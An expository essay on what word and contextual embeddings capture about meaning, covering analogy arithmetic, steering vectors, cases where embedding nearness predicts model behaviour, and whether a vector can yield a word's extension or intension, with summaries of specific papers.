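The vector king − man + woman matches "queen" exactly on the first three dimensions. But its cosine is 0.89 with "queen" and 0.94 with "king", so the nearest word is "king". The answer becomes "queen" only if we exclude "king" from the candidates.

Real spaces behave in much the same way, and the standard programs exclude the input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them as answers. He tested word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text on Mikolov's set of analogies, which has 14 categories such as capitals, currencies and plurals. The word nearest to the computed vector was the third input word ("woman" in the example) in 93 per cent of cases and the second ("king") in 5 per cent.

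Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test with vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when they allowed the input words as answers. The answer was then usually "king", or the corresponding word in other analogies, rather than "woman".

A little algebra shows why input words win, and why the two studies could differ over which one. Scale every vector to length 1. Call the start word s, the target t, and the offset taken from the example pair o. The calculation lands on s + o, and the target beats the start word only if

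(s + o)·t > (s + o)·s, which rearranges to o·(t − s) > 1 − s·t

The left side measures how well the example offset matches the one we want, and the right side measures how dissimilar the start word and the target are. Since 1 − s·t equals half the squared length of t − s, two offsets of equal length need a cosine above 0.5 to pass the test. We can read the sum as "woman" plus king − man or as "king" plus woman − man, so "queen" has to pass twice. Which input word the search returns instead depends on which test "queen" fails.

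*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also concludes that the offsets in the standard test pairs aren't similar enough for the arithmetic to work. The offsets could still be quite similar. In 300 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.2 of zero, so offsets with cosines of 0.4 with one another would be far from random, but the arithmetic would still fail.

Excluding the input words from the candidate answers creates the opposite problem, because the method can then return the right answer for the wrong reason. Linzen tested a method that ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. It scored 0.70 on plurals, since the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave a score of 0.45. If the offsets were consistent, reversing the questions should not affect accuracy,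 but it fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on American cities and their states, and from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals.

The offsets did help. Over all categories, the best-performing vectors scored 0.60 with the full method and 0.24 with the nearest neighbour alone. But the vectors with the lowest overall score, 0.53, gained the most from the offset, so ranking spaces by their analogy scores could put the one with the most consistent offsets last.

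Excluding the input words from the possible answers also affected a well-known claim about prejudice. Researchers had reported that embeddings complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". Nissim and colleagues point out that the programs could not have returned "doctor" or "computer programmer", whatever the vectors were. When they allowed the input words, the programs returned "doctor" and "computer programmer". They still maintain that embeddings contain human biases, and that other methods detect them better.

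The cosine between two vector offsets is the same in either order, but people's judgments of analogies can depend on the order. Varma describes an experiment in which 1,102 participants rated how similar the relation in one pair of words was to the relation in another. The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 when the order was reversed. Reading "angry : smile" first can suggest that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. If "exhausted : run" comes first, it can suggest that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry.

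Nissim and colleagues note that by 2019 researchers no longer used the analogy task to evaluate contextual embeddings. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes later work that uses analogies to probe or fine-tune language models. It reports that models generally do worse on purely semantic analogies than on sets that include grammatical ones.

The idea that differences between vectors can carry meaning survives in steering vectors. To make one, researchers record a model's activations (the contextual vectors at some layer) on many passages that express a concept and many that don't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the result to the activations while the model is writing should bring the concept out in the text. Averaging over many passages removes much of what is peculiar to any one of them, which a single subtraction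 like king − man can't do.

### Hierarchies

Every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. Cosine is symmetric, so it can't by itself express this one-way relation between a category and its members, but other properties of vectors could. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1), so "dog" has everything "animal" has and something more. The difference dog − animal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal" but not to "dog", and that asymmetry would be enough to tell which word is more general.

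Cowley, Lau and colleagues treat it as well established that language models encode hypernymy (the relation of "animal" to "dog") in their geometry, citing a 2025 paper by Kiho Park and colleagues on the geometry of hierarchical concepts. A direction that encodes hypernymy would be better evidence about categories than nearness is. It still would not show which animals the model's vector for "dog" applies to, since "wolf", like "dog", has everything "animal" has and something more.

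### The same arrangement in different directions

Icy water goes with 1 °C and boiling water with 100 °C. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, asked whether a language model's vectors reflect this kind of correspondence between two quite different sets of concepts. Their main model was gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with 26 layers. The method has four steps:

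1. Make a steering vector for each of 18 water words, such as "snow", "steam" and "boiling water", and for every degree from −20 to 110 °C. Each vector comes from 72 prompts with contrasting continuations. For −20 °C, one continuation states that the thermometer reads about −20 °C and the other that it shows no clear figure.
2. Within each set, subtract vectors to get "moves" from colder to warmer. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. There are 49 such moves in each set.
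3. Within each set, compute the cosine distance between every pair of moves, which gives 1,176 numbers for water and 1,176 for temperatures.
4. Rank the numbers in each list and measure how well the two rankings agree, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

For example, if the change from icy to boiling water is more like the change from cold to hot water than the change from cool to warm water, then the change from 1 to 100 °C should be more like the change from 8 to 55 °C than the change from 15 to 35 °C. Neither comparison sets a water vector directly against a temperature vector.

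At layer 10 the correlation was 0.62. To see how much of this could arise by chance, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the pairing thousands of times, so that boiling water might go with the temperature for snow, and recalculated the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, and 95 per cent of them were below 0.41. The average is above zero because moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar. The moves from icy to warm water and from icy to boiling water both start at "icy", and however the labels are shuffled, their two counterparts also start at the same place. Only the gap between 0.62 and 0.31 is therefore evidence for a correspondence.

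The corresponding moves point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07 between a water move and its temperature counterpart. The arithmetic of king and queen would not work here, since adding the move from icy to boiling water to the vector for 1 °C would not bring it near the vector for 100 °C. Neither set has a single "warmer" direction of its own, as the average cosine between moves was only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius temperatures. A researcher who looked only for shared directions would have concluded that the model doesn't relate the two sets.

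Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features.

Three familiar metaphors gave similar results. Vectors for literal warfare (attack, defend, retreat) were arranged like vectors for argument (criticise, justify, back down), and vectors for size like vectors for importance. The texts used to make the vectors avoided phrases that would mix the two sides, such as "attack her argument". The third result, for food and ideas, is fragile. At layer 10 it lost statistical significance when a single pair was removed, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed to steer the model.

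A comparison of five professions, which matched doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, for example, mostly failed. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions beat the shuffled baseline. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together for the method, but concede that the model may treat them differently. The results for temperature, and for the metaphors of war and size, held up in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

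Many of the numeric vectors barely worked as steering vectors, which is one reason for caution about the agreement. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Celsius vectors averaged between 0.19 and 0.50 depending on the layer, while the water words averaged at least 1.09. A vector labelled "37 °C" may therefore do little to make the model write about 37 °C. At layer 10, though, the agreement held when Cowley and colleagues dropped the weakest fifth of the word–temperature pairs, so bad vectors don't seem to have produced it. Another reason for caution is that the ranks come from cosines, and stretching a dimension can change their order.

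Cowley and colleagues chose the pairings themselves, using what they knew about water. Their experiment shows that the arrangement fits the pairing people would expect much better than it fits a random one. They did not search all possible pairings for the best fit. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the correspondence. Cowley and colleagues say that showing this would take evidence about the model's internal circuits.

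### When nearness predicts the wrong thing

A relation that the model uses should show up in its behaviour. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, tested this for phrases such as "enthusiastic" and "witty", which people put in prompts to shape what a model writes. They wanted a vector that represents how a phrase changes the output, rather than the contexts in which the phrase occurs.

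To get one for "enthusiastic", they had the model write an enthusiastic article. They then went back to the plain prompt, without the word, and calculated which small change to the embedding of its first token would most increase the probability of that same article. Averaging this change over 100 prompts gives the vector. In symbols, with e(x) the embedding in the plain prompt x and o the enthusiastic article, it is the average of

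∇ₑ₍ₓ₎ log p(o | x)

Jones and colleagues use the cosines between these vectors to form an "operational thesaurus", which lists phrases that have similar effects on the model. For comparison, Jones and colleagues asked people whether they would expect a request for one quality to produce another. Three annotators judged each pair, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. The interesting pairs are very close in the model's thesaurus, but people say they should not go together.

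They then tested up to 30 such pairs for each model and task, with 100 prompts per pair. GPT-4 compared the text written with the phrase against the text written without it, and decided which showed more of the unexpected quality. The baseline used pairs that people say should not go together, without consulting the model's vectors. In the "writing" task the model wrote articles, letters and the like, and in the "editing" task it revised its own answers to ethical questions. The figures are average rates at which the predicted side effect appeared:

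| Model and task | Pairs close in the model's thesaurus | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0% | 44.0% |

Asking Llama 3 for an "enthusiastic" text made the text more dishonest than the plain version 97 per cent of the time. Asking Mistral to make a text "witty" made the text more harassing 78 per cent of the time. These figures are based on comparisons, so a text rated more dishonest could still be only slightly dishonest. GPT-4 was a reasonable judge. Human annotators agreed unanimously on three quarters of 200 examples, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 97 per cent of those.

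Distance predicted failures less well than closeness did. When two phrases that people expect to go together were far apart in the thesaurus, the predicted failure appeared in under a third of writing cases for both models, which was still better than the baseline.

The vectors in this study predicted the models' behavior well, which is why they are poor evidence of what "enthusiastic" means in English. People who ask for an enthusiastic article aren't asking for a dishonest one. The models may link the two because enthusiastic writing on the web is often advertising, which exaggerates. If so, they treat association as meaning, much as the older benchmarks did with Freud and psychology. Jones and colleagues do not investigate the causes. They tested two small models that are now old, so the particular pairs may not carry over to current models.

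They also mention that their thesaurus can't represent hierarchy. They would like it to capture one-way relations, which a single cosine can't do. For example, asking for "intelligent" text might always make it engaging, while asking for "engaging" text doesn't make it intelligent.

### When a direction has the wrong label

Steering vectors allow a more direct test of whether a direction represents what its label says, because one can add the vector to a model's activations and see how its behaviour changes. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested Llama 2-7B-Chat in this way on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one kind of behaviour. In the set on short-sightedness, a typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun subtracted the activations for the patient answer from those for the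 impatient one, averaged the differences over 250 questions, and added the resulting vector while the model answered 500 new questions.

He measured the effect by comparing scores for the two answers, where the score, or logit, is the number from which the model computes an answer's probability:

effect = (score of impatient − score of patient, with the vector) − (the same difference, without it)

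On average the effects were positive, meaning that the vector moved the model towards the behaviour it is named after. But 29 to 43 per cent of individual answers moved away from it, depending on how Braun had worded the training prompts. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

The geometry of the training data predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. Each question gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is their average. The more the differences vary in direction, the more they cancel out and the shorter the steering vector is relative to them. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, this ratio is the inverse of their mean cosine with the steering vector, so the mean cosine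 would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Braun concludes that some behaviours are not represented well by any single direction, though he notes that his evidence is a correlation from one model and one steering method.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, adding instructions, worked examples or both, and none was consistently the best. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, partly because some prompts already contained the answer and others stopped just before it, so the model was predicting a different next token when Braun recorded its activations. The vectors presumably contain some of that difference as well as any information about short-sightedness.

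Despite this, vectors from different prompts tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that two directions have nothing in common, just as it didn't for water and temperature. But it is hard to speak of "the" direction for short-sightedness when several nearly perpendicular ones could equally be given that name. The name comes from the researcher who chose the training questions, and is a hypothesis about what the vector does. Braun's tests support some of these hypotheses strongly and others hardly at all.

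## Can the intension or extension of a concept be recovered from its vector?

The vector for "cat" is a point, whereas the word's extension is a set and its intension is a function, so one cannot read either directly from the vector. Some method has to turn the point into a set, and the question is how much of the result comes from the vector and how much from the method.

Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, distinguishes a concept (the meaning of a word) from its referents (the entities the word can apply to). He argues that a model which represents both as points needs some further structure to connect them. Researchers have tried several kinds:

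| Bridge | How it gives a set | What someone has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Accept everything close enough to the word's vector | Vectors for things, and a cut-off |
| Region | Accept everything inside a boundary | Vectors for things, and the boundary |
| Classifier | Accept whatever a trained function accepts | Vectors for things, and labelled examples |
| Formal model | Translate the vector into a description of a set in a logical model | The model, and examples of correct translations |

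Vectors for things are hard to get from text. The extension of "cat" consists of cats, and as Emerson notes, most real-world entities never appear in text. A space trained on text has vectors for "cat", "tabby" and possibly "Garfield", but none for the cat next door. An experimenter can write and embed a description of that cat, but the experimenter has then already connected the cat with the words.

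### No cut-off for tigers

Suppose that the things of interest do have vectors, with these invented similarities to two words:

| Animal | Similarity to "tiger" | Similarity to "lion" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengal tiger | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Lion | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Albino tiger | 0.66 | 0.45 |

A similarity cut-off of 0.75 for "tiger" excludes the albino tiger. Lowering it to 0.65 includes the albino tiger but also the lion. No cut-off includes both tigers without the lion, because the lion's score lies between theirs. Similarity to a word is something like typicality, and an animal can be a tiger without being a typical one.

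One could drop the cut-off and assign each animal to the nearest word. This works in the table, since the albino tiger is nearer to "tiger" than to "lion". But it requires a list of words that exclude one another. If the list also includes "Bengal tiger", the Bengal tiger is presumably nearest to that and so no longer counts as a tiger. The cosines alone don't show which words exclude one another, like "lion" and "tiger", and which can apply to the same thing, like "tiger" and "animal".

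A region can have any shape, so it can include the albino tiger and exclude the lion. Regions can also represent generality, because the region for "dog" can lie wholly inside the region for "animal". Emerson traces the idea of using regions to the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and warns against instead representing each word as a probability distribution over the space. Suppose the animals are spread over an area 20 times as large as the area for dogs. Each distribution has a total probability of 1, so at the point for a dog called Rex, the density for "animal" is about a twentieth of the density for "dog". If the same cut-off applied to both words and fell between these two densities, Rex would count as a dog but not as an animal. A much lower cut-off would fix this, but if the distributions tail off gradually, it would also count wolves as dogs.

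Comparing the contexts in which words occur does not supply the regions either. One proposal is that a general word should occur in all the contexts of the more specific words under it. Emerson cites a counterexample from the linguist Laura Rimell, in which "mane" is a likely context for "lion" but not for "animal".

A classifier can easily separate the tigers from the lion by subtracting each animal's similarity to "lion" from its similarity to "tiger" and accepting everything above zero. The differences are 0.22 for the Bengal tiger, 0.21 for the albino tiger and −0.24 for the lion. This classifier is linear, meaning that it draws one flat boundary through the space. The stretches of the space that word2vec's training objective permits can change the order of a word's neighbours, but they leave the two groups separable by a flat boundary.

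### Where the labels come from

The subtraction works because someone already knew that it had to exclude the lion and keep the albino tiger. Other flat boundaries group the animals differently. "Accept everything with a similarity to 'lion' above 0.5" accepts the Bengal tiger and the lion but rejects the albino. Unless three points lie in a straight line, a flat boundary can pick out any of their eight subsets. In 300 dimensions, it can pick out any subset of 301 points in general position. So we learn almost nothing from the existence of a boundary that separates the tigers from the lion. We would learn more if a boundary fitted to some of the tigers classified the others correctly.

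Sutton and Cristianini (2020), in *On the Learnability of Concepts*, ran this kind of test with words in place of things. They took ten word lists that psychologists had compiled by hand, on subjects such as family, health and anger. They trained a linear classifier on half of each list, mixed with an equal number of other words, and tested it on the remaining half, mixed in the same way. Over 1,000 repetitions with GloVe, a standard set of static embeddings, the average accuracy was about 0.9 for every list. It was 0.5 both for lists of random words and for the real lists when each word had a random vector. Training on text had therefore placed the words on each list in roughly the same part of the space.

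An accuracy of 0.9 on a half-and-half test is still a long way from recovering a set. For the list of positive emotion words, the classifier accepted 90 per cent of the listed words it had not seen and 7.9 per cent of the others. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, those rates would give about 350 correct words from the list of 392 and nearly 7,900 wrong ones. (Some of the "wrong" ones may be happy words that the psychologists left out, but surely not most of them.)

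The classifier also learned the psychologists' idea of the category from their list. If they had put "pretty" under health instead of positive emotions, the classifier would have been trained on that grouping. But the labels don't fully determine what it can learn, because no labelling makes a random list predictable. Some groupings are easier to learn from the space than others, and the labels determine which of those the classifier learns. Sutton and Cristianini also mention an earlier experiment by Sommerauer and Fokkens, in which word2vec vectors represented properties such as having wheels or being dangerous better than size and colour, and colour is the property that makes the threshold misclassify albino tigers.

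### Facts about countries

Every country has a name that appears in the news, so countries avoid the problem of things without vectors. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used this to test whether word2vec vectors contain facts about the things words stand for. They looked up the attributes of 260 countries and 1,645 cities in FreeBase, a public database of facts. For each attribute, they trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1) to predict the value from the vector. They trained on 60 per cent of the places, tuned on 20 per cent and tested on the remaining 20 per cent.

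The split matters a great deal here. The vectors had 1,000 dimensions and there were only about 156 training countries, so a flat boundary could have fitted practically any labelling of those countries, however silly. Only the results for unseen countries are evidence:

| | Guessing the commonest or average value | From the vectors | From FreeBase itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no attributes, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
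| Numerical attributes, ranking error (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The last column is a practical ceiling, from a model that received the attributes as input and only had to copy them. The results for cities followed the same pattern. The accuracy of 0.90 is only slightly higher than 0.86 because most yes-or-no attributes are false of most countries, so always answering "no" does well. On the F-score, which gives credit only for finding the attributes a country has, the figures were 0.13, 0.51 and 0.77.

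The model placed unseen countries on the right continent with an accuracy of 0.98, against 0.84 for guessing. "African country" is a general term, so this is about as close as anyone comes to recovering an extension from word vectors. The model also did well on latitude and longitude, and better on income per head than on total income, presumably because journalists write more about rich and poor countries than about large and small economies. It could predict telephone calling codes because codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and codes beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. It did worse than guessing on ISO's numerical country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order. Gupta and colleagues explain that how people talk about a country doesn't reflect an arbitrary number. A text might state that Spain's code is 724, but word2vec can't easily keep one such statement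 because it averages over all the contexts of "Spain". A large language model, however, may well complete the sentence correctly.

The test relied on a database that already matched the name "Kenya" with facts about Kenya. Given that match, the vector for "Kenya" carries enough information for a classifier to identify Kenya's continent, but the test doesn't show that the vector itself establishes the match.

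Herbelot and Vecchi (2015), in *Building a shared world*, tried the fourth bridge in the table of bridges, a translation into a formal model. Each dimension of their target space is a predicate, and each value is a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "no". In an invented example, the entry for "tiger" assigns "all" to "is a mammal", "most" to "has stripes" and "no" to "can fly". The albino tiger is consistent with this entry because "most" allows exceptions. They learned the mapping from lists of properties that people ascribe to things, with quantifiers added, and report that it produced good descriptions, at least within a limited domain. The descriptions give the degree of overlap between sets, for instance that most tigers are among the striped things. They don't identify which things are tigers, since many different pairs of sets overlap to the same degree.

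### "Triangular" and "trilateral"

Vectors might represent intensions better than extensions. In Quine's example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may share an extension, but an embedding space easily separates the two phrases because people write about hearts and kidneys in different contexts. This separation seems to reflect a difference in intension.

A difference between two words' vectors may not reflect a difference in intension. "Triangular" means having three angles and "trilateral" means having three sides. Any closed figure with straight sides that has three angles must also have three sides, and vice versa, so among such figures the two words have the same extension in every possible world, and hence the same intension. Yet their vectors are bound to differ, because "trilateral" appears in reports of talks between three governments, while "triangular" appears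 near words like "bandage" and "sail". A contextual embedding can separate the geometric sense of "trilateral" from the diplomatic one, but even within geometry "triangular" is an everyday word and "trilateral" is a rare one, usually used to make a point about definitions. The vectors for this pair differ for the same kind of reason as those for hearts and kidneys, which is that the words are used differently, even though this pair has the same intension.

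A defender can reply that vectors are more fine-grained than intensions. Someone might realise that a figure has three sides before realising that it has three angles, so perhaps a good theory of meaning should distinguish "trilateral" from "triangular". A finer description can still determine a coarser one, as a street address determines a city although one city has many addresses. If every vector belonged to exactly one intension, the two words could have different vectors but the same intension.

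This reply is correct but incomplete, because we still need to know which vectors belong to words with the same extension. We can't tell from distance, since "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together but have different extensions, while "triangular" and "trilateral" have the same extension but may be far apart. The text does contain other evidence, however, including explicit statements that a figure with three sides has three angles.

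### Entailment from text

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is. "This is triangular" and "this is trilateral" entail each other when said of the same figure, so a reader who could work out all the entailments from text would know that the two words share an intension. That reader would know a lot about how the intensions of different words relate, but still not which function the shared intension is.

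In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a system can learn about meaning from text alone. The text includes assertions, which give indirect clues to meaning, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions are equal. The system only has to build representations that agree with the real meanings about which expressions are equivalent, without recovering the meanings themselves. The researchers prove that even this can be uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it in general, and conclude that assertions do not carry enough signal to reproduce meaning relations fully. The proof concerns formal languages, and they discuss how these differ from natural language.

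*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that writers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, one of which is not to say what the listener already knows. A writer who has just written "Lola is a cat" will then not add "Lola is an animal", because the first sentence entails the second, but could add "Lola is asleep", which is new information. An ideal language model, one that has learned the probabilities of such text perfectly, gives the redundant sentence a very low probability.

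Low probability alone doesn't show that a sentence is entailed by what came before, because "Lola is a truck" is also very unlikely here, but as a contradiction. We also need to know how unlikely a purely redundant sentence is. Exact repetition could provide that standard, since every sentence entails itself. Merrill and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, the model's probabilities determine which sentences entail which. They also decoded entailments from a model they had trained on text from simulated writers of this kind.

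In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on natural sentences with many datasets and models. It detected entailment well above chance, though imperfectly, but the pattern that the theory associates with entailment indicated its absence, and vice versa. They attribute this reversal to the original derivation, which did not properly allow for the redundancy in human writing. Writers are redundant when they draw conclusions, sum up, or restate a point for readers who missed it, and each of these puts an entailed sentence after the one that entails it.

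This is good evidence that predicting text well involves tracking something about entailment. The probabilities contained the information, but the theory predicted the wrong sign, and Merrill and colleagues found the right one by checking sentence pairs whose entailments were already known. The test therefore still relied on labels. They settled only a single binary choice, but without them the test would have given systematically wrong answers. Even perfect knowledge of entailment would leave open what the sentences are about, since one can reinterpret the words in a way that preserves every entailment.

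### From a definition to a word

A definition is the closest ordinary language comes to stating an intension. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can produce a word from its definition. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, examples of descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description to complete. For instance, "Earth's natural satellite" should produce "moon". The concepts came from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. The model gave the exact word intended 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

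Some of this may be recall, since definitions of everyday objects are all over the web. Xu and colleagues tested for simple copying by including one false example, which paired the description to be completed with a random string instead of the right word. With only that example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples for *other* concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The model did worse when they scrambled the word order of the descriptions, so it wasn't just picking up keywords.

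They also took the model's internal vector for each description and compared the pattern of similarities between concepts under different sets of examples. After 24 examples, this pattern correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120. The similarities correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings in SimLex-999, which is higher than the agreement between individual raters. (A model can exceed that agreement, because averaging over raters removes much of their individual noise.)

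These vectors are much better evidence about concepts than the static ones Gupta and colleagues used. But in this task the model produces a word from a description and never has to pick out an actual moon. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the shared structure arises without needing real-world reference. Exact matching also requires finer distinctions than intensions provide. Given "having three sides", the model should produce "trilateral", and "triangular" would count as a mistake, although both words apply to the same figures in every possible world.

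### Should a word's vector give its extension at all?

Emerson would not accept matching definitions as enough. He takes the goal of semantics to be describing the meanings of all utterances in a language, which he thinks requires a model to connect words to the world, including perception. The model also has to determine whether a word applies to a new entity, allow for borderline cases such as a vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl, and represent that some words are more general than others. He doubts that adding regions or classifiers to pretrained vectors can meet these requirements, because the vectors may already have lost information, such as which expressions in a text referred to the same thing. He would rather train on text and perceptual data together. His own models learn a classifier for each word, and he admits that they take a lot of computation to train. He suggests that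 readers who disagree with his conclusions first examine his goals.

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, do disagree about the goals. They hold that "words do not refer, speakers do". In their example, "The red cat is chasing a mouse", the cat may have ginger fur or a coat of red paint, the mouse may be a computer device, and in the right setting the sentence can describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. The sentence's reference depends on what the speaker means by it on the occasion, but the meaning of the expression itself has to be common to all these uses. Westera and Boleda identify that meaning with an abstraction over the uses, which is what a word vector is.

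They reject the usual fallback, that a word means what a typical speaker means by it. "Jack and Jill got married" typically conveys that they married each other. If the sentence meant that, "Jack and Jill got married to their childhood friends" would be a contradiction, but it isn't.

Westera and Boleda also think it is a mistake to look for entailment between word vectors. The vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, not encounters with cats, so strictly it represents the concept of the word "cat". That concept does not entail the concept of the word "animal", even though being a cat entails being an animal, because nothing can be both words. Four years earlier, Boleda had worked on the experiment with countries, which she and her colleagues described as a step towards combining conceptual and referential meaning. Westera and Boleda hold that a theory of expression meaning needs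 no such combination, and they include one of Boleda's own later papers among their examples of confusing the word with the thing.

If this is right, the failure to recover an extension from a word vector is not a defect in the vector, because words have no extensions apart from speakers. The position is consistent, but it defends vectors by giving up the claim that they determine which things "cat" applies to. It also has to explain why a speaker can't mean just anything by an expression and why the expression's meaning limits what a listener will understand, both of which Westera and Boleda accept. For "cat", those limits depend a good deal on which things are cats. Someone who points at an ordinary truck and says "that's a cat", without joking or speaking metaphorically, has said something false. Most people would explain this by what "cat" means, but an abstraction over all uses of the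 word includes mistaken uses like this one.

### What vectors can hold once there is a model

None of this is a limitation of vectors as a notation. Quigley (2026), in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*, proves that vectors and matrices can encode extensions and intensions exactly. The construction starts from a formal model, which lists the entities and possible worlds and states what is true of each entity in each world. It then goes like this:

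1. Give every entity and every world a dimension of its own, so that each is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
2. Write "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1).
3. Write the intension of a sentence as a matrix with one column for each world, containing the sentence's truth value there.
4. To find out whether the sentence is true in a world, multiply the matrix by the vector for that world, which selects the right column.

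With three worlds and an animal called Rex, the columns might be:

| Sentence | Actual world | World 2 | World 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rex has a heart | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Rex has a kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two sentences agree about the actual world but differ in world 2, so they get different matrices. Quigley proves that different intensions always get different matrices, for predicates as well as sentences. "The figure is triangular" and "the figure is trilateral" get the same matrix because they have the same truth value in every column. Learned vectors do the opposite, since they follow usage. Quigley notes that necessarily equivalent sentences get the same matrix in this system and leaves finer distinctions to other work.

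Most of the paper is about which operations on these matrices are linear, meaning that they respect addition. Necessity is not. Take two worlds, and write P₁ for the matrix of a sentence that is true only in the first, P₂ for one true only in the second, P₁₂ for one true in both and P₀ for one true in neither. Adding the columns shows that

P₁ + P₂ = P₁₂ + P₀

A linear test for "true in every world" would have to return 0 + 0 on the left and 1 + 0 on the right, which is impossible. "True in the first world" passes, with 1 + 0 on both sides. Quigley shows that with finitely many worlds, the only linear tests are those that check whether a sentence is true in a single world, check whether it is false in a single world, or give the same answer for every sentence. "Every" and "some" also have no linear test when they range over two or more things. Such words need a sum followed by a decision,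 such as counting the worlds where the sentence is true and checking whether that is all of them. Neural networks routinely combine sums with non-linear steps, so this is no great obstacle to them.

The source of the table's entries matters for recovering intensions. Someone stipulated, for example, that Rex has a heart but no kidney in world 2. Quigley describes the encoding as compatible with a learned word embedding but distinct from it, and the theorem doesn't show that training on text would fill in the columns correctly, or at all.

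In *Lexical Semantics and Model Theory*, Kornai and Kracht (2015) describe vector models as models of "concepts in the head", whereas formal semantics is meant to describe things in the world. But they point out that after forty years, formal semanticists had left the mapping between the elements of a model and reality largely unspecified. This does no harm in mathematics, because the objects of the theory are themselves sets. But a set labelled CAT in a logician's model needs something to connect it to cats just as much as a vector does.

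### Whose extension?

A formal model assigns each word one intension, but speakers don't all agree on what a word covers. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, used embeddings to measure how far people differ. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts in 100 to 150 characters each: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. A sentence encoder, a model that gives a whole passage one vector, turned each definition into a point. For each pair of people i and j, they computed

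dissimilarity = (1 − cosine of their two definitions) / 2

and they defined the *sharedness* of a concept as 1 minus the expected dissimilarity between two people chosen at random. It ran from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", which corresponds to average cosines of about 0.57 and 0.69. Broad concepts were the least shared in all three groups. They had also expected people to agree more about natural kinds, since plants and roses are there for everyone to see, but found no such advantage.

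Durstewitz and Buehler's second measure, *idiosyncrasy*, is the share of variation in these dissimilarities that comes from particular people being consistently far from everyone else. It was between 65 and 73 per cent, which they take to support the view that people have stable concepts of their own. But each person defined each concept only once, so the figure could reflect odd choices of words that day as well as lasting differences in understanding. Four in five participants were not native speakers of English, which may have added to the variety.

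They then tested whether a person's definition of a concept predicts how that person applies it. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of the concept. For a plant, the choice might be between a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot. They predicted that each person would choose the description with the higher cosine similarity to that person's own definition. These predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance and 89 per cent for participants repeating their own earlier choices.

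Using a *different* participant's definition gave 60.6 per cent, so a participant's own definition added only 2.4 points. By the published counts, always guessing the more popular answer to each question would have been right 72 per cent of the time. That guess requires knowing the answers in advance, which the embedding method did not, but it suggests that the vectors missed much of what people have in common and most of how they differ. The vectors may not be the only cause of the weak predictions, because psychologists have had great trouble showing by any method that people's definitions predict their classifications.

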